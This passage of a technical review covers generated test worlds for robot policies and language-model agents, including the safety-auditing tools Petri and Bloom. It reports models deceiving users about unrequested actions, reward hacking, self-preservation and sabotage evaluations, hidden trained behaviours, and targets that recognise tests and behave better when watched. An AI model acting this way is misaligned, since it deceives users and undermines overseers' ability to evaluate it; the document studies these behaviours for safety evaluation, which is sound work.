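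The videos also showed that the policy failed with new objects because it often chose a familiar object over the one in the instruction. When told to put the pink brush in a bowl, for example, the robot went for a banana. A tester can see this mistake before the gripper touches anything.

The simulator was less informative when Choromanski and colleagues compared different policies on new objects, because all the policies had low success rates and were hard to rank. New objects were the most disruptive change in the study, so the comparison was weakest where testers would most want to rely on it.

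People also chose the four kinds of change and the options within each, such as three cloth colours and five small toys. This part of the study sampled only from that short list, though an image editor could add almost anything to a photograph.

### Finding unsafe behaviour without endangering anyone

Choromanski and colleagues let AI make more of the choices in their safety tests. Each scenario combined an image with a request to the robot. They were not looking for plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter can block those without running the policy.

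Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed the generated scenarios and kept those that met three conditions. The scenario had to contain a hazard, such as a knife or a full glass, require both the image and the request to judge the risk, and leave something for the robot to work out. For example, the request might be to "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles was unsafe, or to put something on a counter where one likely spot was too close to the edge. Other scenarios involved an object that the robot had to hold in a particular way, or a person within reach.

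In one scenario, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and its gripper touched a person's hand as it reached in. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. Choromanski and colleagues recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

Both mistakes are visible without accurate physics. The laptop test depends only on whether the robot moves the scissors before closing the lid, not on how the screen cracks. Video models are therefore a good way to look for these failures, especially when a real test could injure someone.

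The study doesn't report how many scenarios were run or how many ended in unsafe behaviour, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. It also didn't test the same scenarios in a coded simulator. Scissors and a laptop are easy to model once someone has thought of combining them, though a realistic human hand is harder. The study shows that a world model can find these failures without that modelling work, but it doesn't show that a coded simulator would miss them.

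The system had other limits in 2025. Eight seconds is too short for many household tasks. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Contact with small objects was particularly difficult to simulate. People also had to score every video.

### Why unusual scenes are the hardest to trust

A world model learns from recordings, so it is likely to be least accurate in scenes that are rarely recorded. Testers want those scenes because a policy is also most likely to fail in them. An unfamiliar scene may also make the policy move in unfamiliar ways, which takes the model further from its training data.

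Training on general video should help, since it includes many laptops and scissors even if robot recordings don't. The results with cloths and toys suggest that it helps somewhat. But a model that renders an object convincingly may still be wrong about what happens when a robot squeezes it.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 900 of 1,000 unusual scenes, and the world model shows the wrong outcome in a random 20% of the scenes. The tester sees 80 of the 100 real failures and 180 false ones, so 69% of the observed failures are false. If the model were wrong in only 5% of the scenes, the tester would see 95 real failures and 45 false ones.

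The 20% error rate would hardly affect a ranking. A policy with a true success rate of p would appear to succeed at a rate of

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

A policy that really succeeds 90% of the time would score 74%, and one that succeeds half the time would score 50%. Scores would rise linearly with real success rates, so with enough trials the two would correlate almost perfectly. A simulator can therefore rank policies very well even when most of the failures it reports are false.

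Searching for failures would make this worse. A search for low scores tends to select unsolvable mazes, and it would also select scenes where the video model wrongly shows a failure.

### Longer episodes

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) extended episodes from eight seconds to 30. The main obstacle to longer episodes is that a video model usually trains on real frames, but in a simulation it has to continue from frames it generated itself, so small mistakes carry into the next input and grow.

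Their solution, Step Forcing, gives the model practice with its own mistakes. The model generates a frame by starting from random noise and removing it in four steps. A partly noisy frame is

xₜ = tε + (1 − t)x,

where x is the real frame, ε is noise, and t falls from 1 for pure noise to 0 for a clean frame. During training, the model performs one step itself, for instance from t = 0.75 to t = 0.5. It then has to predict the clean frame from this slightly wrong result, with earlier frames that contain similar errors.

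Training sometimes uses real frames with added noise instead of frames the model generated, because the recorded actions might not match a generated scene. For example, if the model has drawn the gripper to the left of a cup, closing the gripper shouldn't lift the cup, even though it did in the recording. Using both kinds of frames helped. For the wrist camera, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real video was 231 with the full method, 258.5 without the generated frames, and 294 without the real frames.

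Jeon and colleagues tested eight policies in 4,186 simulated episodes that started from the first images of real trials in RoboArena, a large robot benchmark. The simulated scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard. The episodes took 100 hours of computing in total on an H100 GPU.

This ranking result is impressive, but each policy's score is an average over roughly 500 episodes, which hides many individual errors. The simulator also computes the arm's position by adding up the policy's movement commands, as if nothing ever blocked the arm. The policy may therefore never get the signal that a real arm would send when it jams against a drawer.

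*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how video quality declines over 40 seconds. The table uses the same kind of distance from real video, so lower values are better.

| Video model | First 8 seconds | Last 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Video Diffusion | 174 | 444 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 203 | 290 |
| Wan 2.1 | 197 | 321 |
| Wan 2.1 with added memory | 35 | 98 |

The memory keeps the first frame permanently, along with summaries of recent and more distant frames. Wan 2.1 with this memory produced a last eight seconds closer to real video than any other model's first eight seconds, though its distance from real video still almost tripled over the episode. It was also far ahead at the start, when there was little history to store, so memory may not be the only difference between the versions with and without it.

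Even a long, clear video is useless as a test if it doesn't reflect the policy's actions. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of feeding actions into Wan 2.1 and scored how closely the arm's path in the video matched its real path. With no action input, the score was 0.158. Cross-attention, a standard way for a network to draw on a separate input, raised it only to 0.162. Drawing the planned movement as an image and attaching that image to the video input raised the score to 0.353. But RoboWorld also uses cross-attention and ranks policies very well, so the weakness doesn't seem to affect every model.

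### Can software score the videos?

Jeon and colleagues replaced human scorers with GPT-4o. It receives one frame per second and scores each episode from 0 to 5, with partial credit if the robot was making progress when the simulation broke down. Scoring episodes only as successes or failures reduced the rank correlation with the leaderboard from 0.970 to 0.922.

Partial credit helps with ranking but makes it harder to tell why a run failed. A score of 4 can mean that the robot nearly finished or that the video model failed while the robot was handling the object. In the examples examined, the picture was usually stable until the robot touched an object, after which objects could fall apart or change shape.

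GPT-4o's scores were also too high, averaging about one point above human scores on about 100 episodes, and it sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had changed. It scores each half of an episode separately and the higher score counts, so a robot that puts a cup on a shelf and later knocks it off can still get full marks.

Ma and colleagues trained a smaller vision-language model to do this kind of scoring. People had rated simulated episodes from 0 to 3, where a score of 2 or higher meant that the outcome matched the real trial. On more than 5,000 videos, the model gave the same score as people 87.8% of the time and was within one point 99.2% of the time. The second figure includes any errors between 1 and 2, which reverse the judgment of whether the outcome matched.

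Simpler measures of video quality can be misleading. Background stability, for example, is very high in a frozen video, and Ma and colleagues found that it had a correlation of −0.45 with the human ratings. They also report that their own world model, GigaWorld-1, improves on strong existing models by 14.9% in "evaluator-alignment metrics". That figure is an average of six measures of the generated video, such as image quality and the accuracy of the arm's path, and doesn't measure how often simulated and real outcomes agree.

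One test compared a robot's real success rates with those predicted by world models on four tasks, including folding paper boxes and pouring fries into a container. World models from a public competition often overestimated the robot's success, whereas GigaWorld-1 came closer to the real rates. Veo underestimated success, so testers can't apply the same correction to every world model. Overestimates are especially risky in safety tests because they can hide real failures.

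### Spacecraft, mines and other edited backgrounds

RoboWorld also tried scenes far outside ordinary robot data. Jeon and colleagues used an image editor to move 175 starting images to eight settings, including a spacecraft, an operating room, a mine tunnel and a disaster site. People checked the results by hand and kept 746 scenes. Jeon and colleagues don't report the total number of edited images, but if they edited every starting image into every setting, there were 1,400, and people rejected nearly half.

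Policy scores in these scenes correlated at 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard, which comes from ordinary rooms. Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that the method could evaluate robots safely before anyone sends them to such places, but they ran no real trials in the new settings. The high correlation shows that changing the scenery hardly changed the ranking, as one would also expect if the edits created no new difficulties.

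The edited episodes changed only the first image, keeping the original instruction and the robot's starting position. The video model had learned from ordinary robot recordings, so a picture of a spacecraft gives it no reliable way to simulate weightlessness. A coded simulator could make objects float by setting gravity to zero, even if its spacecraft looked much less realistic.

Ma and colleagues show GigaWorld-1 handling new foods, containers and tabletops, and generating both successes and failures such as spills. These are selected examples, so they don't give an error rate for unfamiliar scenes.

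They also argue that training on general videos of physical events makes a world model a better evaluator. Adding such videos to their robot data raised the average of seven video measures from 0.565 to 0.614. The gain came from one measure, the stability of surface textures, which correlated negatively with human ratings in the same study (−0.42). The average of the other six fell from 0.619 to 0.612.

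A stronger test would repeat some of the unusual scenes on a real robot and compare each outcome with the world model's. Choromanski and colleagues did this on a small scale with cloths, toys and safety props. One of RoboWorld's eight settings is an aircraft cabin, where a similar check could use a mock-up instead of a real plane.

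## How are test worlds made for agents that are themselves language models?

An agent that rebooks flights or edits code works in an environment made of text: its instructions, the messages people send it, and the results of its tool calls, such as looking up an order. Simulating this environment doesn't require realistic physics or camera images. A language model can write a program in advance that produces the text, with a database, tools and success checks. It can also generate each reply itself during the episode, much as a video model predicts the next frame. Li and colleagues call the first approach symbolic synthesis and the second neural synthesis.

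Suppose an agent cancels an order in an online shop. In a coded world, the order's entry in the database changes from "paid" to "cancelled", and every later lookup returns the new value. In an improvised world, the model that plays the shop has to keep track of the cancellation, and forty messages later it may report that the parcel is on its way. But improvised worlds are more flexible, because a model can invent a worried colleague or a leaked memo when a test needs one, while a program can respond only in ways its author provided for. Agent World Model, EnvScaler and Agent-World use coded worlds to train agents. Petri and Bloom use improvised worlds to test how a model behaves under pressure or temptation.

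### Building a world around its tasks

Agent World Model (AWM), from February 2026, is a pipeline in which GPT-5 writes ordinary software. Despite its name, it isn't a network that predicts what happens next. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it to build 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks and 35,062 tools.

GPT-5 starts from 100 popular website names and describes new apps and services in areas such as shopping, travel and finance. A filter keeps those whose users create and change records and discards those whose users mostly read, such as news sites. Another filter removes near-duplicates, and a cap limits the number in any one category.

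For each of the 1,000 remaining descriptions, GPT-5 first writes ten tasks. It then designs a database with the tables those tasks require and fills it with records meant to make every task possible from the start. Next, it specifies a set of tools and writes the Python code for them. The agent can read or change the database only through these tools, which follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to find and call outside software.

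As in OMNI-EPIC, code that crashes goes back to the model for repair, up to five times. To save money, Wang and colleagues tolerated errors in up to 10% of the output at each stage, and 100 worlds cost about $57. The median world has 18 tables and 35 tools but only 121 records. A real shop has far more records, so an agent that lists and reads them all might succeed in training but fail in a real shop.

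Each task also comes with code that compares the database before and after the attempt. For a cancelled order, it might check that the order's status changed and that no other order's did. GPT-5 makes the final judgement, because a fault in the world could make a good attempt look like a failure. It reads the code's results and the record of the attempt, then chooses one of four verdicts: completed, partially completed, agent error or environment error. The reward is 1 for completion, 0.1 for partial completion and 0 otherwise. A badly formatted tool call ends the attempt with a reward of −1.

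The separate verdict for environment errors would help a tester exclude failures that weren't the agent's fault, although in training agent errors and environment errors both earn zero. Two language models reviewed 100 of the worlds; one judged that bugs blocked 14% of the tasks, and the other 11.5%. The agents trained in AWM never solved 24% to 28% of their tasks. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks are difficult, but bugs could explain around half of the unsolved tasks.

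### What did agents learn in these worlds?

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 3,315 tasks in 526 of the worlds, then tested them on three benchmarks that were not used in the pipeline. BFCLv3 measures whether a model calls functions correctly. τ²-bench puts it in customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a phone company. MCP-Universe uses real online services, such as maps and financial data.

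To compare coded worlds with improvised ones, Wang and colleagues also trained models on the same tasks and tools but had GPT-5 make up the tools' replies. The table shows the scores of the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Source of the world's replies in training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 53.83 | 26.44 | 6.70 |
| GPT-5, improvising | 52.53 | 31.30 | 6.15 |
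| AWM's programs | 65.94 | 33.45 | 11.17 |

Coded worlds also beat improvised ones on all three benchmarks at the other two model sizes, though some of the differences are small. On MCP-Universe, the 8-billion-parameter model's gain is about eight more solved tasks out of 179.

The large gain on BFCLv3 came mostly from easy tests. The score rose by 26.7 points on the tests that needed the fewest tool calls and by 1.1 points on the hardest. On the multi-turn part of the benchmark, which most resembles AWM's own tasks, the score rose from 43.88 to 45.00. The model also got worse at recognising when it shouldn't call a tool, probably because the reward for correct formatting always favoured calling one.

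The gains also depended on how the agents were trained. AWM's agents normally see only the last few turns of an episode, in both training and tests. When the 4-billion-parameter model trained on full histories in the same worlds, it scored 55.35, 15.92 and 6.15 on the three benchmarks, almost the same as before any training (54.92, 15.83 and 6.15). Relying on the checking code alone, without GPT-5's verdict, helped just as little. A disappointing result from a set of generated worlds may therefore reflect the training method more than the worlds.

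### EnvScaler and Agent-World

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing collections of tasks and uses a language model to infer what kind of environment each task implies. The model then writes the environment. A testing agent sends 100 requests to the environment's tools, some deliberately invalid, and a checking agent reads the code to judge whether each response was right. Environments that score below 85% are discarded. The process produced 191 environments with about 7,000 scenarios. The reward is the share of checklist items that the final state satisfies, and code checks every item.

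Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger one in 140 environments, then trained it further by reinforcement learning in the other 51. Its score rose from 28.88 to 41.88 on the multi-turn part of BFCLv3, and from 60.00 to 72.50 on ACEBench-Agent, another test of tool use. Reinforcement learning alone produced about two-thirds of the gain on BFCLv3 but only about a quarter of the gain on ACEBench-Agent.

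*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to search the web for real data on each theme and build databases from it, whereas AWM invents its records. A second agent wrote the tools. The collection has 1,978 environments and 19,822 tools. A task stays in it only if a test agent reaches a consistent answer in at least two of five attempts. Like SPADE's hints, this filter can't distinguish an impossible task from a valid one that is too hard for the agent.

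Agent-World also adapts its tasks to the agent's failures. After a round of training, the agent attempts new tasks in 100 environments, five from each of 20 categories. A diagnosis model reads the records of the failed attempts, ranks the environments where the agent is weakest, and writes guidelines for tasks that practise the missing skills. Agent-World then generates more tasks of this kind, whereas OMNI-EPIC moved towards easier tasks when its robot failed.

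Two of these rounds raised the 14-billion-parameter agent's score from 52.4 to 55.8 on BFCL V4 and from 29.5 to 38.1 on the database section of MCP-Mark, another benchmark of MCP tools. Dong and colleagues compared the agent only with an earlier version of itself. An equal amount of extra training on ordinary tasks might also have helped, so it remains uncertain how much the diagnosis helped.

### Does the training carry over?

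Dong and colleagues also tested the other systems' 8-billion-parameter agents, which gives an outside check on AWM's results.

| Agent | BFCL V4 | τ²-bench | MCP-Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 40.4 | 26.2 | 2.4 |
| AWM | 40.0 | 34.4 | 2.4 |
| EnvScaler | 47.6 | 37.9 | 5.6 |
| Agent-World | 51.4 | 61.8 | 8.9 |

AWM still shows a gain on τ²-bench here, but not on BFCL. On the simplest function calls, the untrained model scored 90.2 here but only 59.58 in the evaluation by Wang and colleagues, who made every model reach the benchmark's functions through two general tools, one to list them and one to call them. The model apparently knew how to call functions but struggled with that interface. AWM's agents had practised with MCP tools, so much of their improvement on BFCLv3 probably came from familiarity with the interface rather than a broader skill. Difficulty with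 the interface would also explain EnvScaler's very low score of 36.83 in that evaluation.

Agent-World's lead also calls for some caution. Its scores on the three parts of τ²-bench average 54.6, not 61.8, although either figure would be the highest in the table. Its agents also began by imitating 40,000 episodes from a stronger ByteDance model, whereas AWM's agents learned only by reinforcement. The table therefore compares entire training methods, not just the worlds used in them.

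To test transfer more directly, Song and colleagues trained one model on the half of their environments most similar to BFCL's and another on the least similar half. The two scored nearly the same, and both clearly beat the untrained model. This suggests that the agents learned general habits of tool use rather than facts about particular businesses. But similarity here meant similar descriptions, and all 191 environments share one format.

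Agents find it harder to handle a change of format. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models in one of five hand-made environments, including a web shop, a simulated household and BabyAI, and tested them in all five. A 7-billion-parameter model gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. After training in BabyAI, its score in the web shop fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Training in several environments, together or in turn, led to more balanced performance across environments.

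Training in more of the worlds in a generated collection also helps. AWM's smallest agent got worse after training in 10 worlds, improved a great deal with 100, and improved further with 526. Agent-World's average score on four tests rose from 18.4 to 38.5 as the number of training environments grew from zero to 1,978, with smaller gains after 500.

### An auditor that plays the whole world

Training worlds reward an agent for completing its task, but safety testers often look for other behaviour, such as lying to a user about a mistake. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, tests for such behaviour using three language models. The target is the model under test, the auditor simulates everyone and everything the target interacts with, and the judge scores the transcript.

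An audit starts from a seed, a short written instruction to the auditor. For example, the instruction might be to create a situation in which the target finds private information that could clear someone of blame. The auditor invents a company, writes the target's instructions and defines its tools. There is no real mailbox, so when the target opens an email, the auditor writes the email. The auditor can also write the opening words of the target's reply, or roll the conversation back and try another approach, according to Anthropic's description of the original tool.

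Genie 3 didn't have access to SIMA's goals, but a Petri auditor is told which behaviour the seed is meant to bring out and also writes the world's replies. It can therefore steer events towards that behaviour. This helps testers find out whether a model will ever misbehave, but makes it harder to estimate how often it would do so in normal use.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) gives results from January 2026 for 181 seeds. Two auditors ran every seed once on each target, and three judges scored the resulting 362 transcripts per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, rarely helping with misuse or deceiving users. Grok 4 deceived users more than the others did. It tended to take actions nobody had requested and then misrepresent them when the auditor asked.

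These scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often a model misbehaves. Suppose 10 of the 181 seeds give the target a reason to lie, and it lies every time. Its average is 10 ÷ 181, or 5.5%. Ten more seeds of the same kind would raise the average to 20 ÷ 191, or 10.5%, even though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic calls the frequency of such seeds "largely arbitrary".

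Developers and governments nevertheless rely on Petri. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to make it independent of any AI developer. Petri is also used to measure results in research where AI agents try to correct misbehaviour in other models, though Anthropic warns there that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

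### Many scenarios for one behaviour

Petri explores widely, while *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures a single behaviour that a researcher has already chosen, such as encouraging a user's delusions. A model first expands the researcher's description into an account of how the behaviour works and what it would look like. It then invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user, and instructions for the target. Next, a model plays out the scenarios, improvising the user and any tools. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the elicitation rate is the share that score at least 7.

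Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage under instruction, with three sets of 100 scenarios for each model on each behaviour. They say the four evaluations took only a few days to develop.

To check that Bloom's scores are meaningful, researchers gave models hidden instructions to behave oddly in one of ten ways, and compared them with the same models without those instructions. Bloom separated the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can measure a behaviour someone has described to it, but it provides little evidence about behaviours that nobody suspects.

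The best judge model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.86 on 40 transcripts. Gupta and colleagues note that they refined the judge's prompt partly by studying that model's mistakes, which probably helped it.

They also ran each scenario five times. Scenarios with very high or very low average scores gave consistent results across runs, while those with middling averages varied most. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome has the same formula as learnability. These middle scenarios may be the most informative about a model's limits, but a single run of one provides very little information.

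### When the target recognises a test

A target that detects it is in a test, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave better than it would in real use, so the test makes it look safer than it is. Improvised worlds make this more likely because a user may behave implausibly, a tool may contradict its earlier replies, or a secret file may turn up too conveniently.

Anthropic distinguishes these clues from others that are part of the test itself. If a seed is meant to show what a model does with unusual authority, the auditor has to give it that authority, even if doing so looks suspicious. Petri 2.0 is designed to remove only the avoidable clues. A classifier checks each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it and requests a rewrite if something seems implausible. People also revised the seeds to add specific names and background, make the temptations subtler, and introduce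 them later.

Anthropic tested these changes on ten targets. For Claude models, evaluation awareness fell by a median of 21.7% with the new seeds, 37.2% with the classifier, and 47.3% with both. A target counts as aware only if it says that it may be in a test, and Anthropic has no firm evidence of how far the changes reduce suspicion that targets don't mention.

The rate of misbehaviour stayed broadly the same for most targets. Their suspicions may have had little effect on what they did, or they may have kept suspecting a test but stopped mentioning it. However, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Researchers who read the transcripts found that some targets had missed the temptation altogether, because it now appeared late and among routine material. A low score in such a case doesn't show restraint.

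Later work replaced invented material with real material. In March 2026, Anthropic gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Dish, an addition to Petri, runs the target inside the software that surrounds it in actual use, with the real system prompt and tools. Meridian Labs argues that this leaves fewer artefacts for the target to notice and brings its behaviour closer to that of the deployed agent. The auditor also improvises less of the world, because it mainly has to play the user.

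### How much depends on what the auditor reads?

Giving an auditor more material can change what it finds, and not only by making the scene more convincing. In October 2026, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues measured this effect in *Audit tools of the trade*, using Petri to test coding agents for three behaviours: obeying harmful instructions mixed in with ordinary tasks, supporting a bad code change under pressure from a user, and reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible tasks.

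GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each audited two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each of the four auditor-target pairs completed 20 audits with no extra material for the auditor, 20 in which the auditor could browse a real codebase, and 20 in which it could read transcripts of the target's performance on a benchmark for similar behaviour. Three other models scored the results from 1 to 10. The table shows the mean scores for reward hacking.

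| Auditor | Target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.68 | 1.43 | 4.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.70 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.85 | 1.78 | 7.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.78 | 1.32 | 9.07 |

Grok 4.5 appears to reward hack almost never or almost always, depending on which model audits it and what that auditor has read. Across the four auditor-target pairs, giving the auditor transcripts multiplied the odds of a higher score by 24.7 (95% confidence interval 12.4 to 49.2), while giving it the codebase multiplied them by 0.28 (0.15 to 0.52). The reduction from the codebase came from the two pairs with Grok as auditor, because the other two already scored close to the minimum.

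The rise seems to have happened because the auditors learned how to build a better test. A follow-up experiment mostly ruled out that they had instead learned this target's weaknesses from transcripts of its past behaviour. The auditors with transcripts had also received the abstract of the benchmark's paper, and the abstract alone produced most of the effect. With five seeds from another research group that describe reward hacking in different terms, transcripts had no effect, while a library of codebases still lowered the score in three of the four pairs.

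The codebase may lower the scores because a realistic project makes the target behave more responsibly. If so, the higher scores without it exaggerate how much the target would misbehave in real use. Another possibility is that the codebase limits the auditor to one setting where misbehavior is hard to elicit, so the lower scores understate what the target is capable of. The judges' realism ratings rose by more than a point in exactly the two pairs where reward hacking fell, which fits the first explanation. But the auditor's scenarios changed at the same time, so it's unclear from this experiment which explanation is right.

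Neither resource had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours. With GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor, the codebase raised Grok's score for giving in to pressure from 3.35 to 5.00 and lowered DeepSeek's from 5.70 to 4.10. In the tests of harmful instructions, safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from acting as auditor unless it had the codebase, so Slater and colleagues left its pairs out of that analysis.

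### What takes the place of a level space?

Petri and Bloom have no list of parameters, and in principle they can express almost any situation that fits into text. The written seeds, the behaviours the judge scores, and the auditor's tendencies determine which situations a target actually faces.

People wrote the seeds, so they have some of the same limits as a hand-chosen level space. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* includes more than 170 seeds. Each can lead to many different conversations, but the conversations tend to stay close to the seed's theme.

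Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide a rare test of this drawback in *AuditBench*, because they knew what there was to find. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. An investigating agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 30.9% when it could also read the 50 most striking transcripts from a Petri run with 106 default seeds.

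The effect of Petri's transcripts varied by behaviour, which the averages don't show. With the transcripts, the agent recognised models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. For a behaviour labelled "Animal Welfare", the transcripts reduced its successes from 60 to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute Petri's limited help to the default seeds, which mostly offer opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. The auditor could have started a conversation about farming, but it had little reason to. The study used the first version of Petri, and Anthropic has since added 70 seeds.

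Both tools are also limited by what people think to look for. Bloom can't start until someone names a behaviour. Petri's judge scores a fixed set of qualities, but these include how concerning and how bizarre a transcript is, so the scores could draw attention to behaviour that nobody thought to list.

The auditor's habits are the hardest part to inspect because nobody chose the situations that a language model tends to invent, whereas a designer can read a parameter's range directly. Gupta and colleagues had different models write political questions for Bloom. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. Habits also matter when a model acts out a scenario. One of the hidden instructions in Bloom's validation test made the target increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. Given the same scenarios, most models that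 played the user brought out a difference of about six points between the altered and ordinary versions of the target, but GPT-5 brought out a difference of only one.

Slater and colleagues suggest piloting an audit with several auditor models to see how much the choice of auditor matters. Disagreement between auditors would reveal some of their habits, but not the kinds of situation that none of them tends to invent. Models that learned from much the same text may well share such gaps.

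## How can coverage be measured when anything can be generated?

When a search varies a fixed set of parameters, it is simple to record which values it has tried. MADRID, for example, divided a football pitch into 160 cells, so its coverage could be measured by counting the cells it had filled. Generated programs are harder to compare because one might simulate a bridge with moving segments and another an online shop, and no natural set of coordinates includes both. Researchers therefore compare the text of the environments, the situations an agent meets in them, or the ways the agent fails. These measures can rank two generators differently on coverage.

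Even where environments have parameters, counting the settings used can be a misleading measure of coverage. *Enabling Adaptive Agent Training in Open-Ended Simulators by Targeting Diversity* (Costales and Nikolaidis, 2024) shows this with a grid in which an agent looks for a goal. In its deliberately awkward level space, the goal's height depends on the sum of 24 numbers, each of which is −1, 0 or 1. There are 3²⁴, or about 282 billion, ways to set those numbers, but only a few possible heights. Fewer than one in 200 random settings give a sum of at least half the largest possible size, so the goal nearly always lands near the middle. Prioritised level replay and ACCEL, the classical methods tested, found little variety in this space.

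### Comparing the text

OMNI-EPIC's cell coverage, which counts the occupied squares on a map of task descriptions and code, doesn't need parameters. But tasks described in different words can require the same behaviour. *AGENTGEN* (Hu, Zhao et al., 2024) includes an environment in which a nutritionist researches peanut butter powder, drafts a recipe, tests it in a kitchen and finalises it. Suppose another environment has an engineer research an alloy, draft a part, test it in a workshop and finalise it. The two texts share few distinctive words, yet an agent that tends to skip testing would fail in both for the same reason.

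A text measure can just as easily make the opposite error and treat two different challenges as the same. Widening the gap in a bridge from one metre to three changes a single character of the code, but a robot that could roll across before may now have to jump. The measure would probably put both bridges in the same cell.

The count also depends on the size of the cells. A hundred tasks can fill at most 4% of the cells in a 50×50 map, but they could fill every cell in a 5×5 map, in which case a more varied generator couldn't score higher.

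### Comparing what the agent experiences

Teoh and colleagues developed CENIE (Coverage-based Evaluation of Novelty In Environment), which ignores the level's description and looks at what happens when the agent plays it. CENIE stores the states the agent has recently met, together with the actions it took in them. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to these pairs, a combination of bell-shaped clouds that is dense where the agent has often been and thin elsewhere. To score a new level, the agent plays it for T steps, and CENIE calculates

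novelty = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ),

where xₜ is the state and action at step t, and p(xₜ) is the mixture's density there. Unfamiliar steps have a low density and raise the score. The store has a fixed size and drops its oldest entries, so situations the agent hasn't met for a while count as novel again. This is useful because agents forget.

Teoh and colleagues added CENIE to prioritised replay and ACCEL, weighting novelty and regret equally when choosing training levels. Agents trained with prioritised replay solved a maze far larger than their training mazes in less than 10% of attempts. Adding CENIE raised this to close to 50%. On 20 racing tracks modelled on Formula One circuits, it raised the mean return from 392 to 553. Choosing levels by novelty alone also helped, but less, giving a mean return of 465.

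They also measured coverage directly for a two-legged walker, by flattening its states and actions into a two-dimensional map and counting the occupied cells.

| Method | Without CENIE | With CENIE |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised replay | 43.4% | 55.3% |
| ACCEL | 42.5% | 47.6% |

CENIE increased coverage for both prioritised replay and ACCEL, and both produced better walkers. Prioritised replay had higher coverage than ACCEL in each column, but its walkers did worse on the test terrains, so wider experience evidently doesn't guarantee a more capable agent. Teoh and colleagues think ACCEL's gradual increase in difficulty explains why its walkers did better.

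The averaging in the formula is a problem for testers. Suppose a level lasts 250 steps, and 249 of them are familiar, with a density of 0.5, while the one critical step has a density of only 0.001. The level's novelty is 0.72, barely above the 0.69 it would have if every step were familiar. A level where every step is slightly unusual, with a density of 0.45, scores 0.80. CENIE would therefore rate a level with slight variations throughout as more novel than a level with one extraordinary event.

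The score also depends on how far the agent gets. If a level has a strange machine behind a locked door that the agent never opens, the machine adds nothing to the level's novelty score. Random noise, by contrast, inflates the score. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, because a screen full of static always registers as new. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that CENIE is vulnerable to it.

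CENIE also requires comparable states. Comparing states is easy within one game, and it could work in OMNI-EPIC, where the robot has the same camera and joints in every environment. But a flight database and a folder of code have no variables in common. For language-model agents, the obvious solution is to turn each message and tool result into a vector, but this brings back the problems of comparing text.

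### Comparing kinds of failure

Counting distinct kinds of failure comes closest to measuring what a tester wants to know, but somebody has to decide when two failures are the same kind. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares software testing to a survey of insects in a rainforest, where each test is an insect and the tool that analyses the test determines its species. Böhme ran a fuzzer, a program that tests software with huge numbers of randomly altered inputs, on an image library for a week. The fuzzer generated 973 million inputs, which belonged to 5,392 species when sorted by the path each took through the code. None of the inputs crashed the program, so sorting them by crash revealed nothing.

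An agent's failures raise the same difficulty. An agent that hits walls that move sideways and walls that move up and down might have one weakness or two. Huang and colleagues use sibling tasks to check whether a suspected cause produces the same failure again. These tasks can help settle such cases, but testing each explanation takes several more runs.

A count of failures also leaves out everything the agent handled correctly. The count is zero whether the agent passes 100 nearly identical tests or 100 very different ones. Measuring how much the tests' text or the agent's experience varies can distinguish the two cases.

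### Which of two generators covers more?

Suppose two generators each write 100 tests for the same agent. Generator A's tests fill 40 cells and show 4 failures, each of a different kind. Generator B's tests fill 10 cells and show 60 failures, 20 of each of 3 kinds.

| Measure | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | 40 | 10 |
| Failures | 4 | 60 |
| Kinds of failure | 4 | 3 |
| Average kinds found in 10 of the tests, picked at random | 0.4 | 2.7 |

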